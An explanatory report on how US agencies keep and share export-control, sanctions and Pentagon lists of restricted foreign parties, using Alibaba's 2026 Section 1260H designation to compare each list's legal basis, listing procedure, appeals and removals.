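# Information sharing among US agencies about export control and sanctions listings

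## The US lists of restricted foreign parties and what each one forbids

Several US government departments publish lists of foreign companies, organizations and individuals with whom Americans may not do certain kinds of business. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists that restrict what sellers may ship. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists that restrict payments and investments and, in the most severe cases, all dealings. The Defense Department keeps a list of Chinese companies that it considers military, and uses it mainly to limit its own purchases. Each list has its own legal basis and consequences, and a company can be on only one of them.

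On June 8, 2026, the Defense Department added the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba to the Section 1260H List, a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, named for a section of the fiscal year 2021 defense law. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two grounds: an indirect affiliation with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba denies any military tie and has sued to get off the list. On October 26 a judge granted it an injunction against related contract restrictions, but the company stayed on the list, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. That same month, Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce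 being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) described action against the company by Commerce or Treasury as a future risk.

The Pentagon's listing does not itself require an American chip seller to get an export license, but other rules may. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restored license requirements for advanced computing chips sent to certain countries, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The seller of a top-end AI chip would therefore need a license to export it to Alibaba with or without the listing. The seller of a more ordinary chip has to work out whether Alibaba is a "military end user" under BIS rules, since that status would require a license for certain items. The Pentagon's designation does not settle that question, but it gives the seller a strong reason to ask it.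 The law firm Holland & Knight, in a client alert that Mondaq republished, counts the question among the risks of doing business with listed companies.

The Pentagon's designation of Alibaba carries no formal sanctions, so American banks may hold the company's deposits, lend to it and clear its payments. American investors may buy its shares, which trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and no rule obliges anyone to sell them. AFP's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Blacklist Designation* (2026) reported that the company's complaint names JPMorgan, Citigroup and BlackRock among its main shareholders. The listing can still harm Alibaba by damaging its reputation. The company told the court that it was losing backers in the United States, according to AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

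Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with Alibaba or any company that Alibaba controls.

### Export controls and sanctions

The outcomes differ so much because US law restricts business with foreign parties in two main ways, and the Pentagon's list uses neither.

An export control bars an item from going to a certain buyer, country or use without a license. BIS writes these controls into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. An item "subject to the EAR" can remain so after it leaves the country. If a distributor in Dubai wants to resell an American-made server to a company on a BIS list, the distributor may need a license, just as the American manufacturer would have. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, say that an American company may still deal with a party on the Entity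 List, the bureau's main list, but should be careful. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, so its listing does not stop an American from buying the party's products. The EAR also do not in themselves forbid a bank to wire the party money, but the bank breaks the rules if it finances or services an item knowing that someone has exported it, or is going to, in violation of the EAR.

A sanction restricts dealings with a person, whatever the item involved, and often applies when no item is involved. OFAC's sanctions mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the President emergency powers over foreign-owned property. A Treasury rule, *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property*, describes those powers as extending to blocking or prohibiting nearly any transaction in property in which a foreign national has an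 interest, including imports and exports. OFAC can use less than its full power. It can freeze everything a company owns in the United States, or only forbid Americans to buy the company's shares.

A full sanction stops Americans from shipping goods to the target, as an export control can, but an export control does not affect the target's bank account. OFAC generally needs a connection to an American person or the American financial system, while an export control applies to the item even without one. In March 2024, BIS imposed license requirements on parties that Treasury had already sanctioned under 14 programs. One reason it gave was that the new rule would reach resales abroad that involved no American person or bank. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds, Expands Export Controls on Parties Sanctioned by OFAC* quotes the bureau describing the rule as a "backstop".

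Politicians and journalists often call all of these lists "sanctions lists". So does the Sanctions Lists Harmonization Act, the bill that supplies the usual set of six, which the House of Representatives passed in September 2024 (text in the Congressional Record, *Sanctions Lists Harmonization Act*, 2024). By the distinction above, three of the six are sanctions lists, two are export control lists, and one is a list for government purchasing.

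| List | Keeper | Legal authority | Who is on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List (Specially Designated Nationals) | OFAC, Treasury | IEEPA and other statutes, through executive orders | Parties that OFAC designates under programs on terrorism, weapons proliferation, drug trafficking, Russia and other matters | Freezes property under US jurisdiction; bars Americans from nearly all transactions |
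| NS-CMIC List (Chinese military-industrial companies) | OFAC, Treasury | Executive Order 13959, as amended in June 2021 | Companies in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors, and some of their owners and subsidiaries | Bars Americans from buying or selling their publicly traded securities |
| Sectoral Sanctions List | OFAC, Treasury | Executive Order 13662 and directives under it | Firms in certain sectors of the Russian economy | Bars specified dealings, such as new long-term lending to Russian financial firms |
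| Entity List | BIS, Commerce | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; EAR part 744, supplement 4 | Foreign parties that act, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | Requires a license for some or all items subject to the EAR |
| Military End User (MEU) List | BIS, Commerce | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; EAR section 744.21 and part 744, supplement 7 | Named foreign military end users | Requires a license for specified items |
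| Section 1260H List | Defense Department | Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 | Chinese military companies operating in the United States (188 entities in June 2026) | Bars Pentagon contracts with them, and brings in other purchasing limits |

### Treasury's three lists

The SDN List is the most severe of the six. OFAC (2025), a notice of designations made on January 10, 2025, describes the standard effect: all property of the named persons that falls under US jurisdiction is "blocked", and Americans generally may not engage in transactions with them. A bank must freeze a blocked account, so the owner keeps title to the money but cannot use it. OFAC can license particular transactions or whole classes of them. Its "50 percent rule" extends the block to any company at least half owned by blocked persons, even if the company itself is not listed. If OFAC had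 put Alibaba on this list, the chip seller, the bank, the investor and the Pentagon buyer would all have had to stop dealing with it unless they held a license.

The NS-CMIC List restricts only investment. The order behind it lets the Treasury Secretary list companies that operate, or have operated, in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors, along with companies that own them or belong to them. Americans may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities. The ban also covers derivatives and funds, and OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* applies it to an index fund no matter how small the company's share of the fund. Americans may still buy the company's goods and services, and this order does not stop them from selling to it. Banks need not freeze any assets, but they must reject a prohibited trade and report it to OFAC within 10 business days.

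The ban begins 60 days after a company joins the list. For 365 days after the listing, an American may still trade the securities in order to divest, but is not required to. An investor may hold the shares indefinitely and go on collecting cash dividends, but after the 365 days may not sell them without OFAC's permission. The 50 percent rule does not apply. The ban covers a subsidiary only if Treasury lists it too and the names match exactly, so an American may buy shares in an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company.

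The third Treasury list, which the bill calls the Sectoral Sanctions List and OFAC calls the Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List, names parties in certain sectors of the Russian economy. Numbered directives set out what Americans may not do with them. Directive 1, for the financial sector, forbids dealing in new shares or in new debt with a maturity above a set limit. OFAC's *Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions* gives that limit as 90 days in July 2014 and 30 days two months later. For debt issued since November 28, 2017, it has been 14 days, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The aim was to deny Russian banks American capital without freezing the assets they already had. The list is separate from the SDN List, but OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* warns that the same party may be on both. Dealings with such a party are forbidden even if the directive would allow them.

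### Commerce's two lists

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert their goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. The grounds for listing have since widened, and the government can now list a party if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The party need not have broken an export rule or even handled an American product. The End-User Review Committee (ERC), an interagency committee chaired by Commerce, generally makes the decision.

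Each entry sets its own terms, with one column listing the items that need a license and another giving the policy for reviewing applications. The license requirement may cover every item subject to the EAR, including the low-technology goods that BIS classes as "EAR99", which exporters could otherwise send to most countries without a license. The most common review policy is a "presumption of denial", under which applicants should expect a refusal. Almost none of the usual license exceptions are available. An entry can also be an address with no company named, in which case the license requirement applies whenever any party to a transaction uses that address.

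The November 2026 listing of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the government suspected of passing on advanced chips, is typical in form. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reported that Commerce listed it and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, required licenses for items under US export controls, and presumed that license applications would be denied. The listing did not freeze Megaspeed's money. If BIS listed Alibaba on the same terms, a chip seller would need a license to supply it with even the simplest component, but banks and investors could carry on much as before.

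Subsidiaries are a weak point of the list. A listed company's branches and operating divisions are restricted along with it, but a separately incorporated subsidiary is not, unless it acts as a front or agent for the parent. BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027.

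The Military End User (MEU) List is narrower. Exporters need a license to send listed companies the items specified in a supplement to the EAR, and nearly all license exceptions are unavailable. Unusually, the license requirement also covers military end users that are not on the list, which names only those the government has identified so far. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* states that the list is not exhaustive and that exporters must investigate buyers who are not on it. By contrast, the NS-CMIC List ban applies only to parties that OFAC has named. If Alibaba's chip supplier searches the MEU List and finds no match, it must still investigate whether the buyer is a military end user.

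### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H requires the Secretary of Defense to publish the list every year until the end of 2030. A company qualifies if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States, does some kind of commercial business, and meets one of two further tests. It must either have ties of ownership, control or affiliation to certain Chinese military, security or government bodies, or contribute to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military ends. The second test is broad enough that the June 2026 notice lists the solar manufacturer JA Solar solely because Beijing has given it the industrial-policy titles "Little Giant" and "Single Champion", which the department treats as state assistance tied to military planning. That update removed 10 entities and added 65, 17 of them parent companies, by the count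 of Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) at Holland & Knight. The department, under its newer name, the Department of War, gives the total as 188 in a release reprinted as MilitarySpot's *DoW Releases List of Chinese Military Companies in U.S* (2026).

The section itself attached no penalty to any of this. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that it requires only publication, whereas the older law that it followed, Section 1237, had authorized the President to use emergency economic powers against such companies and so laid the ground for Treasury's NS-CMIC sanctions. Congress has since put consequences on the 1260H List one statute at a time:

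- The ban on direct contracts, in force since June 30, 2026, widens on June 30, 2027 to goods and services that include anything a listed company has produced or developed.
- Since January 17, 2026 contractors may not use a listed company's AI products in performing a Pentagon contract, unless they get a waiver. With Alibaba and Baidu now on the list, that rule covers two of China's large AI developers.
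- From December 18, 2026 the Pentagon may not buy 3D printers from listed companies, apart from some for intelligence and electronic warfare. It must also phase out their computers and printers by 2029.
- The BIOSECURE Act will stop all executive agencies, not only the Pentagon, from buying listed companies' biotechnology or funding it with grants. Holland & Knight expects this to take effect by June 2027.

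Another rule denied Pentagon contracts to firms that share lobbyists with a listed company. In October, Alibaba won a preliminary injunction that bars the government from denying contracts to firms because they use Alibaba's lobbyists. All the other consequences of being listed still apply.

### Other lists and the search tool that combines some of them

BIS keeps two more lists. The Unverified List names parties whose identity and use of American goods the bureau has been unable to confirm through an end-use check. Exporters may not use license exceptions for them and must get a signed statement before shipping them an item that needs no license. The Denied Persons List names people and companies that have lost their export privileges under an order, and nobody may deal with them in ways the order forbids. During the House debate on the harmonization bill, Representative Gregory Meeks cited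 the Unverified List to defend having several lists, saying that a South Korean company the government could not verify should not face the same penalties as a North Korean nuclear agency.

The State Department publishes a list of parties debarred from the arms trade, its own nonproliferation sanctions, and the Cuba Restricted List, which names entities with ties to Cuba's military and security services. A task force chaired by the Department of Homeland Security lists companies connected to forced labor in Xinjiang, and US customs officers presume that those companies' goods are inadmissible. The Federal Communications Commission's Covered List identifies telecommunications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk, and the commission denies new equipment on the list the authorization required for sale in the United States.

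An exporter checking a buyer usually begins with the Consolidated Screening List, which Commerce's International Trade Administration publishes online. It combines the four BIS lists, the State Department's nonproliferation and arms-trade lists, and Treasury's lists, including SDN, NS-CMIC and the Russian sectoral list. OpenSanctions, a database that compiles such lists, counted 24,187 entities in it in September 2026. The search tolerates misspelled and transliterated names and scores how close each match is. It leaves out the Section 1260H List, the forced-labor list, the Covered List and the Cuba Restricted List, so compliance offices have to check those separately. A search for Alibaba, for example, would not bring up the Pentagon's 1260H designation. UNC Charlotte's guide, *Prohibited Entity Lists*, refers readers to the Federal Register for the 1260H List.

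The tool has no legal force. Restrictions come from the agencies' own actions, and a party may be restricted even if its name is missing from the tool. The tool updates every morning, but only from the files that each agency supplies, and its page, *Consolidated Screening List*, advises users to check the Federal Register and the agencies' lists before acting on a result. Parts of the page are out of date. It still gives the 90-day debt limit of July 2014 for the Russian sectoral list, and for the NS-CMIC List it cites Executive Order 13974, which the President revoked in June 2021.

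## How each agency adds and removes names, and who it consults

Commerce adds a company to either of its lists after several departments vote on it. OFAC decides whether to add a company to a Treasury list, usually after the State and Justice Departments have reviewed the file. The Defense Department's leaders decide which companies qualify for the Section 1260H List. Because Defense votes on Entity List additions, it learns of them before the public does. Commerce has no vote on Defense's list or Treasury's, and may first learn of a new name when the other agency publishes it.

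| List | Who decides | Who takes part before publication | Who may take part | Who has no set role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List and MEU List | End-User Review Committee (ERC) | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy | Treasury | Justice, Homeland Security |
| SDN List | OFAC's director, sometimes the Treasury Secretary | State and Justice, typically | Other departments, if OFAC thinks it appropriate | Commerce, Defense and Energy, unless a program's own order names them |
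| NS-CMIC List | Treasury Secretary | State | Defense, if Treasury thinks it appropriate | Commerce, Energy |
| Section 1260H List | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Defense only | Any department that the Secretary of Defense chooses to consult | Commerce, State, Treasury |

### The committee behind Commerce's lists

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets the ERC's procedure for both the Entity List and the MEU List. CustomsMobile's copy, current to August 2026, has the same text. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", Treasury. The supplement does not define when Treasury's participation is appropriate, and BIS leaves Treasury out when it describes the committee in its FAQs.

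Any committee member may propose an addition to the Entity List. If Defense officials, having put Alibaba on their own list, wanted it on the Entity List too, their representative would send a proposal to the chair, who would have to circulate it to the other members. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless all the members agree to postpone. The supplement sets no deadline for circulating it, so Commerce, which chairs the committee, has some control over when the 30 days begin. Inside Trade's *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (2026) covers a bill that would require the committee to vote on changes that other agencies propose.

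The committee adds a name by majority vote. If each department has one vote and Treasury is absent, three of the four must agree, so State, Defense and Energy can put a company on Commerce's list over Commerce's objection. The committee must also name the section of the EAR that justifies the entry. Where that section leaves the terms open, the committee sets the license requirement, the policy for reviewing applications and any license exceptions. Defense could therefore win the vote on Alibaba and still get a narrower restriction than it had proposed.

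The final decision counts as approval by every member department, including any that voted no. BIS then drafts and publishes the entry without the interagency review that other amendments to the EAR go through.

The supplement is less clear about what evidence members receive. It requires the chair to circulate proposals, but it mentions "supporting information" only for requests to remove a name. Members need enough information to judge whether an addition meets the legal standard, which requires specific facts. Beyond that, how much of the underlying file they see seems to depend on what the proposing department includes.

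The committee can also restrict sales to a party without listing it publicly. The chair prepares an "is informed" letter telling a particular company that it needs a license for certain sales. The committee may later add the buyer to the Entity List, but until then a department that took no part in the decision would find nothing about it in the Federal Register.

### Appeals within the government

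A member department that loses a vote can appeal. The supplement borrows its appeal route from the system for disputed export licenses that President Clinton set up in *Executive Order 12981* (1995). The department has five days to take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority within 11 days. A department that loses there has five more days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board. Its members are the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. (Clinton's order also gave a seat at each level to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999.)

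The board also has 11 days, after which the head of a dissenting department has five days to write to the President. If every stage takes its full time, a proposal reaches the President about 67 days after the chair circulates it. The order sets no deadline for the President's decision.

A matter also moves up if a stage's deadline passes without a majority. If Commerce and State opposed the Alibaba proposal while Defense and Energy supported it, the two-two split would send it to the advisory committee. The departments could split the same way there and on the board, leaving the President to decide.

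Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend meetings of both bodies above the ERC but cannot vote. Treasury is not a named member of either body, though each may invite other departments when a matter concerns them. Treasury could therefore vote on a name in the ERC but take part only by invitation, or not at all, when the dispute moves to a higher body.

### How OFAC builds a designation

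The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI’s Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024) describes in detail how OFAC adds a party to the SDN List. TFI is the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, the part of Treasury that includes OFAC. The auditors examined the Russia program, but they say OFAC uses the same process in all its programs.

OFAC's listing process starts with policy discussions. Its managers meet often with Treasury's senior officials to review possible targets. They also attend National Security Council staff meetings on targets, the purpose of a designation and its possible side effects. For these discussions, OFAC prepares a "target matrix" that rates the likely impact of each designation as low, moderate or high. A department that attends the meetings can learn a company's name months before it is listed, or learn a name that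 is never listed, without seeing the evidence.

An OFAC investigator gathers evidence to determine whether there is "reason to believe" that the target meets the criteria of a sanctions program, and writes it up in an evidentiary memorandum with exhibits. OFAC relies on that memorandum in its internal review, and later in court if the target sues.

OFAC's managers and lawyers first clear the file on a proposed designation. The file then typically goes to the Justice Department for legal review and to the State Department. Other departments see it "as appropriate". Treasury's intelligence office coordinates with the intelligence agencies to protect classified information. OFAC and State may warn foreign governments shortly before the announcement. The OFAC director, or in some cases the Treasury Secretary, then approves the designation, and OFAC publishes the name. The auditors describe clearances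 and coordination, but no interagency vote and no set way for a department that disagrees to appeal.

The law requires some consultation, and the requirements vary by program. The terrorism rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, allow the Secretary of State to designate foreign persons after consulting Treasury, the Attorney General and Homeland Security. Under the Global Magnitsky program, which covers human rights abuse and corruption, Treasury designates in consultation with State and the Attorney General, according to a Federal Register (2024) notice. Neither provision requires consultation with Commerce or Defense. If Treasury designated Alibaba under an order with similar wording, it could show Commerce the file but would not have to.

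The auditors tested 81 decisions that were open between July 2017 and April 2018. Of these, 44 led to designations, 25 did not, and 12 were requests to leave the list. The auditors found no evidence that OFAC had designated anyone without formal approval, but for 14 of the 44 designations, the electronic case file lacked the signed memorandum that blocks the target's property. Three files lacked evidence of review by OFAC's lawyers, though OFAC's managers told the auditors that the lawyers had cleared every case. One file stayed open for nearly four years after the designation.

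Because of these gaps, another agency that wanted to reuse OFAC's evidence might have to reconstruct part of the record. In the 25 cases that ended without a designation, a department that had not taken part might never know that OFAC had investigated the party, because a decision not to list someone normally produces no public notice. However, the auditors finished their fieldwork in February 2020, before the large expansion of the Russia sanctions, and OFAC has since promised a closing checklist and a new case system.

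### The NS-CMIC List

Executive Order 14032 sets a separate consultation rule for the list of Chinese military-industrial companies. The order, *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (Biden, 2021), named 59 companies in an annex and lets the Treasury Secretary add others. The Treasury Secretary must consult the Secretary of State about each addition, but consults the Secretary of Defense only "as the Secretary of the Treasury deems appropriate".

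That is a small role for Defense, given that its earlier list led to the program. The order gives Commerce no role in choosing names but does not prevent Treasury from consulting Commerce. The order also does not require a vote or set a time limit. OFAC prepares the file, and if the Inspector General's account applies to this program, the file goes through the same internal and legal review as an SDN designation.

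### The Pentagon's own decision

Section 1260H allows the Secretary of Defense to consult other departments but does not require it. In June 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the determinations, and the department's acquisition office published them in the Federal Register. A department that Defense has not consulted sees the finished list and a short statement of grounds for each company. The statement for the train manufacturer CRRC is a single sentence that cites indirect ownership by the commission that oversees state companies. The law requires publication of only the unclassified part of the list, so the public notice may be incomplete.

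The department can also withdraw a list by itself. On February 13, 2026, it announced an update and then rescinded it, and the notice disappeared from the Federal Register. The list it published in June was almost identical to the withdrawn one. According to DLA Piper, the only notable difference was that the June list kept two memory-chip makers, Yangtze Memory Technologies and ChangXin Memory Technologies.

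Members of Congress try to influence the choice of names. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) urged the Secretary to add firms in fields including large AI models, semiconductors and robotics. Such letters have no formal standing in the process. A Commerce official who wanted a company on the Pentagon's list would be in much the same position, because the statute gives other departments no right to propose a name and have Defense decide on it.

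Defense has a vote on the Entity List, but the acquisition office that prepares the 1260H List may not know about every Commerce listing in advance. Under the ERC's procedure, Defense's representative on the committee learns of a proposed listing but is not required to pass the proposal or the evidence to that office.

### Comparing the legal tests

The committee and OFAC also apply similarly worded standards to different questions. For the Entity List, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* gives the standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". OFAC's standard is "reason to believe".

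| List | What the agency must establish | Standard of proof or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The party has been, is, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests | "Reasonable cause to believe", on specific facts |
| SDN List | The party meets a criterion in a particular sanctions program | "Reason to believe" |
| NS-CMIC List | The company operates or has operated in China's defense or surveillance technology sector, or has an ownership or control link to a company that does or to one already listed | A determination by the Treasury Secretary; the order adds no standard of proof |
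| Section 1260H List | The company does commercial business, operates directly or indirectly in the United States, and has qualifying Chinese state ties or contributes to military-civil fusion | A determination by the Secretary of Defense |

The Entity List test is broad, and a company can meet it through no act of its own. BIS's examples include selling weapons in ways that harm US interests, giving false information during an end-use check, and a foreign government's continued refusal to let officials carry out such checks. In the last case, the committee can treat even a company willing to cooperate as a risk, because BIS cannot find out where American goods have gone.

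To list a party, OFAC must find that it meets a criterion in a specific sanctions program; a general finding that it threatens US interests is not enough. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) divides the criteria into two main kinds: conduct, such as taking part in cyberattacks, and status, such as holding a certain government post. Most programs also cover parties that a blocked person owns or controls, or that have given material support to someone engaged in the targeted behavior.

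The 1260H test depends largely on a company's ties. According to Lawfare, the law originally covered companies that the Chinese military owned or controlled, companies that acted on its behalf, and contributors to military-civil fusion. The current test also covers affiliation with civilian bodies. The published case against Alibaba is based on two such affiliations and includes no allegation of a particular shipment, military project or breach of export rules. Defense could use that evidence in a proposal to the ERC, but the committee would still have to decide whether it showed a significant risk of harmful activity. To add Alibaba to the NS-CMIC List, Treasury would have to find that it operated in the defense or surveillance technology sector, or had the required link to a company that did.

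A company that meets the test for one list may be ineligible for another. The June 2026 notice lists Cirrus Design Corporation, an American aircraft maker, as a subsidiary of the Chinese state aviation group AVIC. But BIS may not use its general Entity List authority to list a US person, a term that includes companies organized under American law. The committee therefore could not use that authority to add Cirrus, however strong the evidence of Chinese ownership.

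### Getting off a list

Removing a name from either Commerce list, or changing its entry, takes a unanimous vote of the ERC. Any one member can therefore block a removal, but a department that favors it can appeal to higher bodies, which decide by majority. A listed company may send the chair a written request with evidence. The chair must pass both to every member, and the committee votes under the same 30-day rule. The decision is final within Commerce. Only member departments can appeal, so a company that loses needs one of them to take up its case.

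BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activity behind its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. In a November 2025 rule, BIS (2025) removed entities after reviewing additional information and concluding that they did not pose such a risk. The committee also reviews the lists on its own initiative, and according to BIS it reviews the Entity List once a year. Members check whether the original grounds for listing still apply, whether names and addresses are accurate, and whether affiliates should be added or removed. The Affiliates Rule would let some subsidiaries request exclusion from a listed owner's entry, but the whole rule remains on hold.

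OFAC does not need a committee's unanimous vote. Its *Quick-Reference Guide* gives two grounds on which a party on any of its lists can petition for removal. The first is that the sanction never had a sufficient basis, as in a case of mistaken identity, which the petitioner must show with evidence that existed before the sanction. The second is that circumstances have changed, for example because a listed person has resigned from a post or a company has dissolved. A promise to change does not count. A party sanctioned under two executive orders must argue successfully against both to get off the list.

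On June 29, 2026, OFAC opened an online portal for removal petitions that collects basic information at the start instead of through rounds of questionnaires (OFAC 2026). The portal also takes petitions from parties that the State Department has sanctioned. Petitioners can use it to request a "courtesy document", which lists the unclassified sources behind the decision. The government does not release the classified evidence. If OFAC refuses a petition, the party may apply again, but OFAC may point to its earlier decision if the new petition contains no new argument or evidence (OFAC 2026).

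The portal sets no deadline for a decision. OFAC tries to send any first questionnaire within 90 days, according to the law firm Curtis (2026), which also reported a significant backlog of petitions at Treasury and State. Some petitioners have sued to make the government act on their cases.

OFAC can also remove names on its own initiative, as it did on July 27, 2026, when it took 84 entries off the SDN List. According to Al-Monitor (2026), these were 36 dead people and associated listings, 33 Iraq-related entities from 1991 or 1992, seven defunct or outdated narcotics listings related to Colombia, and eight "disrupted" drug kingpins. OFAC also corrected or added identifying details in 22 entries and cleared up 18 sets of duplicates. The Treasury Department said in *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* that it had conducted an interagency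 review to make sure the removals would not harm US interests, as it does for any removal. It did not name the departments that took part.

An earlier round that year removed 76 outdated entries after a similar review of each one. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* reports that new listings had risen from 880 in 2017 to more than 3,000 in 2024, and that businesses had complained about the cost of checking false matches. Both rounds therefore concentrated on entries that few officials had reason to defend. They are good evidence that OFAC consults other agencies before removing a name, but weak evidence of how it would settle a serious disagreement over an active Chinese technology company.

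An SDN removal does not cancel a separate Entity List entry, which stays until the ERC or a higher body removes it. The consultation rule is different for the companies that President Biden named in the NS-CMIC annex. Before lifting restrictions on one of them, the Treasury Secretary must consult State and may consult Defense.

The Defense Department must consider deletions from the 1260H List at least once a year, and it published a procedure for reconsideration in January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*, a company must give contact details for itself and a representative, state that it wants reconsideration, and support its case with evidence. It can argue that the basis for the listing was insufficient or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply, grounds similar to OFAC's. The petition goes only to Defense. A company that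 is also on the Entity List must make a separate request to the ERC, where Defense has one of the votes.

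## Why the same company is on one list and not another

Most of the Chinese companies that US agencies have restricted are on only one list. *The Urge to Merge* (Goujon, Bouchaud and Qi, 2024), from the research firm Rhodium Group, found little overlap among the lists as of July 1, 2024. It counted 715 Chinese names on the Entity List, 427 on the SDN List, 73 on the Section 1260H List, 70 on the MEU List and 68 on the NS-CMIC List.

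They then calculated that the NS-CMIC List would grow to 927 names if Treasury added every name from eight others: the Entity, MEU and 1260H Lists, the Pentagon's older Section 1237 list, the forced-labor list, the FCC's Covered List, and two short lists that limit federal purchases of telecommunications equipment and chips. The nine lists held 1,055 names in total, so merging them removed only 128 duplicates, and at least 799 of the 927 names (86 percent) were on just one list. The calculation leaves out the SDN List. It also counts a parent and its subsidiary as different names, so it misses cases where one agency has listed the parent and another the subsidiary.

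Even lists with the same kind of penalty overlapped little. Goujon and colleagues found 86 parent companies on the lists that restrict government purchasing, and 12 of them were on more than one. The best-known firms were on more lists. Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision were each on six, though neither was on the SDN List.

Treasury's and Defense's lists of Chinese military companies overlap more, since both grew out of the Section 1237 list. On June 3, 2021, President Biden's order named 59 companies for Treasury's list and Defense published 47 of its own, with "significant overlap" according to Sayari, a vendor of corporate data. A small sample suggests that about half the names still match. Of the first 21 companies alphabetically on OFAC's *Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List* (2021), from Aero Engine Corporation of China to China Aerospace Times Electronics,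 11 are also in the Pentagon's June 2026 notice. This count treats a company's aliases as one name and includes subsidiaries that Defense lists under a parent. It may miss companies that have changed their names, and the sample leans toward aerospace groups, many of whose names begin with A or C. The 2021 edition is still a fair basis for comparison because Treasury had added no companies since then, according to NTD's *Pentagon Pressed to Add to China Blacklist*.

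### The June 2026 update to the Pentagon's list

The law firm WilmerHale's alert *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) divides the June 8 additions into 17 new parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of 15 groups that Defense had already listed. Several of the subsidiaries are American companies, including ZPMC North America, Kiekert USA and BGI Americas. Defense may list only companies that operate in the United States, a condition that American subsidiaries like these meet. BIS generally may not list American companies, so some of the 65 ordinarily could not be added to the Entity List, however well the two departments cooperated.

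Defense removed 10 entities from its list because it found that they did not operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The Jerusalem Post reported that such a removal does not mean the government has cleared the company of military ties. Defense removed two units of the state oil company CNOOC but added another, China BlueChemical. It also removed COSCO Shipping's finance arm but kept the parent company. If BIS or OFAC copied these removals, it would lift its own restrictions for a reason unrelated to its legal test.

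The published grounds for the 17 new parent companies are also hard to reuse. The Defense Department alleges a tie to the People's Liberation Army for five of them: BOE, Novogene, RoboSense, TP-Link and WuXi AppTec. For the other 12, it cites links to the state-assets commission or the industry ministry, industrial-policy titles such as "Little Giant", or an address in a military-civil fusion zone. The entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical, and the entry for the electric car maker BYD is similar but adds an address in a fusion zone.

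None of these three companies was on the Entity List or the NS-CMIC List when Defense named them. The table compares them with two memory-chip makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), and with SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which is on all three lists.

| Company | 1260H List | Entity List | NS-CMIC List | What it may still buy from Americans | Whether Americans may trade its securities |
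|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu, BYD | Since June 2026 | No | No | Items that need no license for China, unless military end-user rules apply | Yes |
| CXMT | Since January 2025 | Approved in 2025, unpublished in June 2026 | No | As above, subject to controls on chipmaking | Not barred by the NS-CMIC order |
| YMTC | Yes | Since December 2022 | No | Items subject to the EAR only under license, which BIS is likely to refuse | Not barred by the NS-CMIC order |
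| SMIC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Items subject to the EAR only under license; BIS presumes denial for items uniquely needed to make advanced chips and reviews the rest case by case | No |

A seller to Alibaba, Baidu or BYD has to do more checking than it did before those companies were added to the Section 1260H list. When BIS created the MEU List in 2020, it wrote that a company's presence on the earlier Section 1237 list would raise a "red flag". Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) cites this as a sign of how BIS would regard the Section 1260H list. If the seller finds no military end use, the sale can go ahead on the same terms as before.

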